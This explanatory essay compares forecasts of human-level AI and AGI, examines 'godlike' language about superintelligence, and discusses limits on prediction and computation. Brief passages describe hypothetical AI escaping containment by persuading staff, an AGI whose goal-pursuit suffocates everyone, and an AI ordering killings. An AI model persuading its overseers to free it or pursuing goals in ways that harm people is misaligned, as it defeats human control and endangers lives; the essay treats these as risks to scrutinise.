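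The way Grace and colleagues combined the answers also makes the gap look larger. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The average takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 50% for HLMI (two percentage points a year) and 79 years for full automation (about half a point a year). If everyone became five points more doubtful, the 50% date would come two or three years later for HLMI and about ten years later for full automation. This helps explain how the date for full automation could move 48 years earlier between two surveys only 14 months apart. At the 10% level, the dates for the two definitions are just ten years apart, but they are still in the wrong order, and that still needs explaining.

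### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also tested a change of wording that should make no difference. They asked half the participants how many years it would take to reach each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and asked the other half for the probability by each of a set of dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away.

People asked to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while people asked for probabilities at listed dates put it 34 years away, in 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the ten to fifteen years by which Sarma and colleagues say such effects can shift estimates. The later answers may come from the list of dates itself, because mentioning 50 years in a question suggests that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait.

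The effect is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. That move probably still reflects a real change in opinion, because both surveys used both versions of the question. Even the half of the 2023 respondents with the later forecast expected a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

For a third version of the question, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it, then extended that rate of progress into the future. The typical result was 19 years. The same survey therefore puts something like human-level AI 19, 24 or 93 years away, depending on the question.

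Forecasts in this survey moved even though the meaning hardly changed, but an older survey suggests that a large change in meaning can also leave forecasts almost the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would together be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a much lower bar than doing *every* task better and more cheaply, so machines should reach it well before. But the researchers gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Many of them may have been answering a vaguer question about when AI will be about as good as people.

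The same label can also have different definitions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and its median date is 2030. The 17-year gap between this date and 2047 doesn't necessarily mean that opinion has moved, because this definition leaves out physical work and cost. The respondents had also chosen to enter a forecasting exercise about AI, so they were a different group from researchers who had published conference papers.

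### Weak and strong AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions from volunteers, avoids vague definitions by listing tests. It has one question for "weakly general" AI and another for "general" AI, which forecasters usually call weak and strong AGI. Each question lists four tests, and a single system has to pass all of them. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes the tests for weak AGI, which a typical college-educated person is supposed to find easy.

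| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to catch the machine out |
| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to | at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | better than 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, working from images of the pages | 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
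| Learning or dexterity | explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model Ferrari from its instructions |

In late October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median of October 2027, while Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which covers strong AGI, had a median of June 2033. The model car probably explains much of the difference, because it is the only one of the eight tests that needs a robot. By early December 2026, the median for strong AGI had returned to April 2030, where it had been in early 2025. It had moved about three years later and then back, without any change in the tests.

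The Metaculus forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. In October 2025 the site's forecasters also expected superintelligence to follow weak AGI by about 33 months. Adding that to the date for weak AGI gives July 2030, nearly three years before the date for strong AGI, even though a superintelligence should be able to pass the strong AGI tests, such as building a model car. Different people answered each question and medians don't add up exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many forecasters were thinking about the name of each threshold more than its tests.

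AI may already have passed most of the weak tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, counted three of the four as passed, leaving only the video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. But he credited three different models, and the question requires a single model to pass all four. A current model could probably manage both the puzzles and the SAT. A model like GPT-6 Astra also seems capable of learning the video game, since it learned the unfamiliar ARC games faster than most people, although those games, unlike *Montezuma's Revenge*, are turn-based.

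The conversation test is harder to settle because nobody runs the Loebner Prize any more, so somebody will have to judge what kind of test would have won the silver medal. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), was resolved as "Ambiguous". The strong question has a different loophole. It can be resolved by a demonstration, a committee vote, or a confident and credible statement from the system's developers, who may have reasons of their own to make one.

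### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. It also questions superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May 2026. An AGI, in this survey, is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as the human labor. (A footnote describes the bar differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which would be harder.)

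The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, the date by which AGI would have arrived in 62.5% of the cases where it arrives by 2100. This calculation is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions, but it makes the headline date about seven years later.

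The experts' date of 2050 also shows that definitions alone do not explain the differences between forecasts. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI, because it excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. The panel also answered more than two years after the HLMI forecast, following a period of rapid progress, yet its date is three years later. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and people with different backgrounds may disagree even about an identical question.

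In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is the technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is the technology of the millennium, like agriculture. It repeated the question in 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The question concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities, so someone could become more confident of AGI in 2030 without changing their answer much.

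The exact question affects what a forecast means. In the 2025 rounds, the institute asked what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" progress, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain of slower progress could also answer 23% if they expected about a quarter of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

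### Disagreement about the same target

Most of the named forecasters who changed their minds this autumn were reacting to the speed of AI research at AI companies. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. After METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, all the forecasters in the next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most confident of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of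 happening before 2029.

They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's estimate is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Other fields may need data that nobody has collected, and faster AI research doesn't necessarily supply it. Someone could accept a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but give it only a one-in-three chance of leading to expert-level AI in every field by the end of that year, which makes their forecast for the second threshold 20%. Much of this disagreement is about how likely the first threshold is to lead quickly to the second, so a clearer definition of either one would not remove it.

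The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast without changing his thresholds much. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason is mathematics, where in three years AI went from adding unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. To the objection that current models are much better at answering well-defined questions than at finding deep new ones, Patel replies that this matters less for AI research, because companies want a method that trains better models and don't need a theory of why it works.

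In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel calls the idea that GPT-6 could automate white-collar work "totally wrong", because current models still lack basic abilities to learn. His forecast depends on automated AI researchers fixing that weakness, so the failures of today's models at office work are not direct evidence against it.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about that step. On Patel's podcast in late November, he argued that the evidence does not justify much confidence that AI could rapidly improve itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

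Past accuracy does not settle who is right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also expected too little progress. It predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% on a recent set soon after the survey closed. These results are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they don't show by how much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level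 AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting the next year. They may disagree mainly about what follows from high test scores, which a year of scores can't resolve.

### How to read a forecast

Before comparing two dates, a reader needs to know what the AI has to do, whom it has to match, whether it has to be in use, and who will decide that it has succeeded. Here are the main forecasts in those terms:

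| Forecast | What has to happen | Compared with | Stage | Who decides | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI (2023) | every task, better and more cheaply | human workers | capability | nobody | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation (2023) | every occupation, better and more cheaply | human workers | capability | nobody | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, strong AGI (December 2026) | four tests, one with a robot | fixed scores and human judges | public demonstration or announcement | testers, developers or a committee | median April 2030 |
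| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professionals | product on sale | most of the panel | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI research without people | the best human researchers | capability inside a company | nobody | probably 2027 |
| Patel (November 2026) | expert work in every field | the best human experts | capability | nobody | by 2030 |
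| Erdil (November 2026) | full automation | not specified | not specified | nobody | median 2040 |

The stage matters because AI companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. If a company built a system that met every other part of the institute's definition but did not sell it, Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027 while the panel correctly said that AGI did not yet exist. The panel's rule could add further delay, since most of its members would have to be persuaded.

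A forecast can't be wrong if it has no definition or scoring rule. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that the report grades its own predictions a year later but never defines this one. Under the weakest definitions, AGI already existed when Benaich made the prediction, while under the strictest it might still not exist decades from now.

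Some disagreements between forecasters shrink when both sides answer the same question. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but these forecasts are 13 years apart partly because they use different thresholds. Full automation presumably includes plumbing and construction, which need robots as well as intelligence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%, and Erdil about 20%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference, and that even 20% is high enough to require a serious plan.

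The same conversion can make a disagreement larger. Erdil was the skeptic in that debate, but he gives full automation a 50% chance by 2040. The institute's experts give their AGI, which is probably an easier threshold, only about a 20% chance by 2039 (25% of 80%). They answered in the spring, before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, and some may have changed their minds since.

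## What does calling an AI godlike claim?

Calling an AI godlike compares it with something people worship, and the investor Ian Hogarth made that comparison deliberately. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the *Financial Times*, Hogarth (2023) wrote that a three-letter acronym "doesn't capture the enormity of what AGI would represent". He instead used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He added that nobody had built one yet, but that it could be beyond human control or understanding and might make people obsolete or extinct.

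Hogarth meant this as a warning. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. At a dinner in London, he asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was, and the researcher said it was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth went home, thought about his four-year-old, and grew angry that a few companies could take such a risk without democratic oversight.

The new name also refers to something different. Hogarth wrote that AGI usually means a computer that can produce new scientific knowledge and do any task people can. A machine could do all that without being better than people at anything, but he describes God-like AI as a superintelligence. Replacing one term with the other skips the question of whether AGI would lead to superintelligence. Later in the essay, Hogarth acknowledges that much of the debate depends on whether AGI will be God-like or merely "human level".

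Other people in the industry use religious language more loosely. Sam Altman has called AGI a "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase Dembski quotes with disapproval in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*. In clips played on the Center for Humane Technology podcast *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"*, Avi Schiffmann, who sells a wearable AI companion, compares talking to an AI with talking to God, because it is always there and doesn't judge. Mark Zuckerberg says that people who want to build "one true AI" sound almost as if they think they are creating God.

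Elon Musk returned to the theme in an interview on *Tablet* magazine's podcast "God Coded", released on December 1, 2026, when the host asked whether people were making an idol of AI. According to InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026), Musk answered that if they aren't yet, they probably will be, and that somebody will inevitably worship AI because a superintelligence will seem more or less divine. He also told an old joke in which researchers ask ever smarter machines whether God exists, until one answers that he does now.

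Musk's prediction that people will worship AI is a safe one, but their worship would be little evidence of what a machine can do, since he also said that people worship just about anything. In the same interview, he described humans as "the gods" to Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is building, according to Giatti's *Were humans created in God's image?*. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* reports that he also said humans would be like small groups of chimpanzees next to a superintelligence. The gods are the makers in the first comparison and the more intelligent party in the second, whereas the God of monotheism is both.

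### Knowledge, power, mystery, authority and goodness

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, matches divine attributes with features that a superintelligence might have. Omniscience, for example, corresponds to access to enormous amounts of data. Uyar doesn't think the machine would be a god, only that people might treat it as one. Even a machine that beat everybody at every task would differ from the God of classical theism in most respects:

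| | God in classical theism | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | every truth, without having to learn it | what it can work out from its data, with some errors |
| Power | anything logically possible | what its hardware, energy and access allow |
| Presence | everywhere | wherever there are connected devices |
| Origin | uncreated, and the creator of everything else | a product of human engineering |
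| Needs | none | chips and electricity |
| Goodness | perfect by nature | dependent on its goals |

Musk comes close to claiming total knowledge. He said that AI would "solve everything you can possibly think of", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026). This doesn't follow from beating people at every task, because people are very bad at some tasks. If the best human traders can predict whether a currency will rise tomorrow 51% of the time, a machine that is right 53% of the time is superhuman. It might make its owner rich, and it would still be wrong almost half the time. It would also need information. However well it reasoned, it could not know how many coins were in a stranger's pocket without some evidence about the pocket. (There are also proofs that no mind could know everything.)

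Hogarth's phrase "transform the world" is a claim about power. Classical omnipotence is limited only by logic, while 24/7 Wall St. takes Musk's remarks to imply that machine intelligence is limited to roughly the energy output of a star. The Sun gives off some 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so a machine at that limit would be enormously powerful but not omnipotent.

A real machine's power would also depend on what it could reach. Even an AI that was a better strategist than any general would command no army until someone gave it one or it found a way to take one. Hogarth's proposed remedy, the Island, relies on this. He would allow experts to build God-like AI only in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, and would ban all other attempts. Companies could sell the result only once it was provably safe. The plan might fail, since the staff would presumably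 talk to the AI, which would be better at persuasion than they are. But it assumes that the AI's power has limits, since an omnipotent being could not be contained.

A writer can also make power part of the definition of "godlike". Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI*, compares some arguments about AGI with the medieval theologian Anselm's proof of God. In Evans's summary, defining God as something that exists proves that God exists, but won't persuade anybody. Likewise, if "godlike" means "beyond human control", then nobody can control a godlike AI, but that doesn't show whether anyone will ever build one.

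Both Hogarth and Musk describe a mind beyond human understanding. A machine that was superior at every task wouldn't necessarily be beyond understanding either, because explaining things is a task, and a machine that did it better than any teacher might be easier to understand than most experts. A machine also doesn't have to be superhuman to be hard to understand. Hogarth pointed out in 2023 that researchers didn't fully understand the language models of the time, which made plenty of elementary mistakes. Engineers can read every number in such a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Research might solve that problem, whereas many theologians hold that God is beyond understanding because God is infinite. It is harder to say whether a much greater mind would remain incomprehensible however long people studied it.

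Hardly anyone in the industry argues that people ought to obey a superintelligence, but Uyar fears that they will. Uyar imagines an AI that has ended a world war and prevented a dozen others, so that nobody questions its ethics any more. It then names 100 people to kill tomorrow for the good of future generations. Uyar compares people's trust in this AI to the way they trust a one-dollar calculator without checking its multiplication. But people can rely on calculators because anyone can check them, and many people have over the years. If the 100 people were killed, nobody could check what would have happened had they lived.

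Even perfect forecasts would not give the machine a right to decide who dies. A patient can believe everything a surgeon says and still refuse the operation. In monotheism, God's authority usually rests on having created people and on being perfectly good, and skill at forecasting would not make a machine either of these things. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes respectable people who spend much of their time discussing "vengeful, Old Testament–like future Gods". A machine that could punish people would give them a reason to comply, as an armed robber does, but that would not give it authority over them.

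Of the qualities attributed to a god, goodness is the least connected with ability. Hogarth, whose sister died of a brain tumor, understands why people hope that a superhuman intelligence will cure cancer. But he retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic without toxic by-products or harm to fish. The AGI invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates.

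Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could object that working out what is right is also a task, so a machine that beat people at every task would be better at ethics. Such a machine might well be better at knowing what is right, but it would not necessarily act on that knowledge, just as a con artist can know that a fraud will hurt the victim and commit it anyway.

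### What scholars of religion have found

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compared popular science books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Geraci found the same three elements in both: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies fit to live there. In books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, people copy their minds into machines, which take over the cosmos and live forever. For a 2010 book with the same main title, Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. His publisher credits him with showing that these ideas influenced what the US National Science Foundation chose to fund.

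The parallel with religion is close for Moravec and Kurzweil, who promise a kind of immortality, but it doesn't fit everyone who expects superintelligence. I. J. Good's account of an intelligence explosion includes no heaven or new bodies, and Hogarth wants to slow AI development down. A forecast can also be correct even if it resembles a religious belief. An article for the Social Science Research Council quotes a historian's definition of millennialism as belief in a coming transformation of society after which everything will be different. Someone who correctly predicted in 1800 that steam engines would remake society would nearly have met that definition.

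More directly, Geraci doubts in *Engineering Prophecies* that better email software and robot navigation are enough evidence to expect "godlike machines". Those examples are out of date now that AI proves famous theorems, but proving theorems is still far from having power over the world.

Enthusiasts' books are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, analyzed tweets by people who described themselves as "blessed by the algorithm". People use the phrase when a platform shows them something they like, spreads their own posts widely or offers them a good gig job. One passenger used it after getting an empty row on a long flight. Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, reads the study as evidence against the theory that modern technology drives out magical and religious thinking. Singler also found AI treated as divine in new religious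 movements such as the Turing Church, and even among firmly atheist transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits.

Singler chose the tweets because they contained the phrase, so they can't show how common the attitude is, and some of the writers were surely joking. But they suggest that software can seem divine without seeming intelligent. The airline's seating program could seem divine to the passenger with the empty row because it produced good luck by rules that passengers can't see, even if the passenger didn't think it was cleverer than a person.

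In 2020, Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska asked people to rate their attitudes to various beings and things. The ratings for AI and robots resembled those for divine beings, while the ratings for humans were closer to those for natural objects. Similar attitudes don't show that people believe AI is like a god, since someone could feel the same mixture of hope and unease about a surgeon.

Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported eight experiments in 2023 in which reminders of God made people more willing to consider an AI's recommendations. The effect arose because thinking about God made people feel small and reminded them that human advisers make mistakes, so it doesn't clearly support Uyar's fear. They also tested whether people were more receptive to AI because it seemed as mysterious as God, and found no support for the idea.

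Machines seem to lose authority when they take on an actual religious role. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found in 2023 that worshippers considered robot preachers less credible than human ones, and that people who had heard a robot preach donated less. None of these studies involved anything like a superintelligence, so they are weak evidence about how people would treat one.

### Three objections to godlike language

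James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is suspicious of the people who use this language. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, he argued that today's technology "prophets" present God-like AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his complaint that the loudest of them are building the systems they warn about. In O'Sullivan's account, Altman casts OpenAI as a champion that bears the terrible burden of creating a God-like intelligence so that somebody can restrain it. Anyone who accepts that story has to let OpenAI build the machine, and stops asking whether anyone should. Timnit Gebru's research institute made a similar argument in 2023, when it called dangerous God-like AI "hype"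 that companies use to attract attention and money.

This is a good reason not to take a company's word for what it is about to create, but people with an interest in a claim can still be right. O'Sullivan also says that superintelligence has "very little to do with any scientific consensus". There is no consensus, but Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers showed that executives aren't the only people who expect machines to overtake humans. Hogarth, who had money in the industry, used the word "godlike" to argue that this outcome isn't inevitable. He urged governments to question AI leaders under oath, and wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that speed up the race.

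Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects even to the milder word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Vallor argues that being superhuman at calculation does not make a machine more than human, and that people who lose sight of the difference come to undervalue human agency. Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable AI urgently needs better governance, but thinks he could make that case without the word "superhuman".

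"Superhuman at chess" seems harmless, since hardly anyone thought less of people after Deep Blue won. An experiment could test whether broader uses of "superhuman" lower people's opinion of themselves. But Vallor's distinction counts more strongly against "godlike". The gods of most religions are persons who love, grow angry and make promises, so the comparison suggests that there is somebody inside the AI. Vallor is sure there isn't, and calls AI tools "dark inside". Even a reader who is less sure can agree that an AI's performance on tasks doesn't settle the question.

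William Dembski, best known as a defender of intelligent design, makes a religious version of this complaint. He calls AGI an idol, a lesser thing that people revere at the expense of something greater, in this case humanity and ultimately God. He draws on a passage in the Book of Isaiah in which a craftsman cuts down a tree, burns part of it to cook his dinner and carves the rest into a god.

Part of his case, that AI was improving only in separate domains, is no longer true. He also ranks makers above what they make. Pascal's calculating machine may have been better than Pascal at some arithmetic, but nobody would call it a higher order of being. Readers who don't already accept this ranking have little reason to apply it to a machine that outdoes them at everything.

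The point about worship doesn't depend on the ranking, however. Dembski asks whether a cult that worshipped advanced aliens would still be idolatrous if aliens superior to people in every way really landed, and he leaves the question open. There is a good case that it would be, even without any religious belief, because superior ability is not a reason for worship. People have greater abilities than chimpanzees, for example, but nobody thinks chimpanzees ought to worship them.

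### When the word is useful

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Hogarth's essay called "God-like AI" sensationalist and an easy target for critics. Another defended it as shorthand for properties traditionally associated with gods, whether or not any god exists. How well this defense works depends on which gods the comparison refers to. A superintelligence would be much more like the gods of the *Iliad* than like the God of classical theism. Homer's gods are far stronger than any human, but they were born, they have favorites, and they make mistakes. Hera takes Zeus out of the war for a while by seducing him and bribing the god of sleep.

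Used in this way, "godlike" conveys how helpless the weaker side can be, which "AGI" doesn't. After losing to DeepMind's Go program in 2017, the champion Ke Jie said that it had played quite like a human the year before but had become "like a god of Go". He was describing how far ahead the program was, and nobody took him to mean that he owed it obedience. The comparison is also informative in Uyar's warning that people may trust a machine more than its record justifies.

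The comparison misleads when people assume that a machine with one divine attribute must have the others. Even if a machine will be vastly more capable than people, we can't infer from that whether it will be kind, and we have no reason to think it would be entitled to rule. The word can also make people feel that they have no say, as believers have none in whether God exists. But a superintelligence will exist only if people build it, power it and connect it to the world. Hogarth's proposals for hearings and a ban make sense only because those decisions are still open.

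## What could no intelligence do, however great?

A superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list limits it would face from physics, logic, computation, measurement and the time that real events take. Some are much firmer than others. A mathematical proof applies to any mind that meets its assumptions, and a law of physics applies to any mind in this universe, but a widely believed conjecture about hard problems may be false. How far people are below each limit matters more for what AI could do.

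### Pinball and the weather

Chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences, is one limit on prediction. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts analyzed a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball slides without friction among three round disks in a triangle and bounces off them perfectly. The player launches the ball and tries to keep it between the disks for as long as possible. Anyone who knew exactly where the ball started could draw its whole path with a ruler and compass.

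Now take two paths that begin parallel, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they meet it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. If the disk has radius *R*, the two directions differ by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. The paths then spread apart on the way to the next disk, which is at least a distance *L* away, so the new gap is at least

*d* × 2*L*/*R*

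With a radius of 2 cm and a distance of 5 cm, the gap grows at least fivefold at every bounce:

| Bounces | Gap between the two paths | About the size of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometers | an atom |
| 3 | 12.5 nanometers | a large protein |
| 6 | 1.6 micrometers | a bacterium |
| 9 | 0.2 millimeters | a grain of fine sand |
| 12 | 2.4 centimeters | more than the radius of a disk |

If two paths of a ball start an atom's width apart, then after 12 bounces one can hit the center of a disk while the other misses it. A player who knew the ball's starting position to the width of an atom could not predict where it would go after that.

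The player is limited by a lack of information about where the ball started, not by the calculation, so more thinking does not help. Better measurement helps, but predicting each extra bounce requires five times as much precision, so measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about four bounces.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a speed. AI Impacts argues that this makes it impossible, even in principle, to do better than atomic precision, but that limit is too strict. A real pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for something that heavy the principle allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ meters, ten million times finer than an atom. The vibration of the atoms in the ball and disks would probably spoil the prediction before that limit mattered. Even if it didn't, the extra precision would add only ten bounces, so the conclusion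 still holds, although the number 12 is not fundamental.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies the same reasoning to the weather. After about ten days, the best simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. Better instruments would extend this limit slowly, for the same reason as in pinball. Some facts about a chaotic system remain predictable, such as how hot an average July will be, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

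Heninger and Johnson also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behavior unpredictable, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. This would be weak protection, since a swindler who writes to a million people doesn't need to know which of them will pay. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that many people already manipulate others well without being superintelligent.

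### Questions with no reliable answer

Logic sets limits that would remain even with perfect measurements. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish. If there were a testing program that was always right, a programmer could write a second program that runs the tester on the second program's own code and does the opposite of the result. If the result is "finishes", the second program loops forever, and if the result is "runs forever", it stops. The tester is wrong about the second program either way, so no tester can always be right.

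This "halting problem" rules out a method that works for every program, but it leaves most individual cases open. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it found one. For 167 years nobody knew whether it would ever stop. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge then used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of the hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof. The proof means that the program would run forever.

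Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. Any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements about numbers without a proof. A superintelligence could add axioms, but the larger set would still leave some true statements without a proof.

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute found a similar limit on predicting the physical world. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows that no such intellect can exist inside the universe it predicts. Suppose that at eleven o'clock someone asks it, "Will the universe at noon be in a state that follows from your having answered no?" If it answers yes, it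 is wrong, because the universe at noon follows from a yes. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because the universe at noon does follow from a no.

The proof doesn't rely on chaos, the speed of light or any limit on computing power. Adding a second machine that specializes in the question the first can't answer doesn't solve the problem, because the two together count as one larger machine, and there is another question that this larger machine can't answer.

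Wolpert also proved that two separate predictors cannot both be certain of predicting each other. For example, Bob could be asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Bob answers yes, he is right only if Alice also answers yes, but then she is wrong, because he did not answer no. If Bob answers no, he is right only if Alice also answers no, but then she is wrong, because he did. So if there were two superintelligences, at least one would sometimes fail to predict the other.

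These limits are the firmest, but they are narrow. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) claims only to have refuted Laplace "in a limited sense", and compares the result to the halting problem. The question a predictor must get wrong is one about its own answer. The proof does not rule out forecasting an eclipse or next year's harvest. A forecast can even allow for its own effects, as when a navigation service predicts what traffic will be like once drivers have seen the prediction.

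### Problems that take too long

Other problems have answers that a computer could find, but perhaps not before the Sun burns out. Xu (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* ("OpenAI used AI to refute a basic assumption that had supported computer science for nearly 30 years"), gives the example of a puzzle in which you have to set switches to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. Chip design and scheduling often involve solving puzzles of this kind.

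Ten on-off switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a computer tries them all, making it a thousand times faster lets it handle only ten more switches in the same time. Cleverer methods skip many of the settings, but for decades the time they needed in the worst case still grew exponentially with the number of switches.

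Checking a proposed setting is easy, however. The most famous question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Here "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts think the answer is no, but by late November 2026 nobody had published a proof either way. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about unpublished results. A fast general method for solving such problems would threaten the encryption that protects bank transactions and nuclear secrets.

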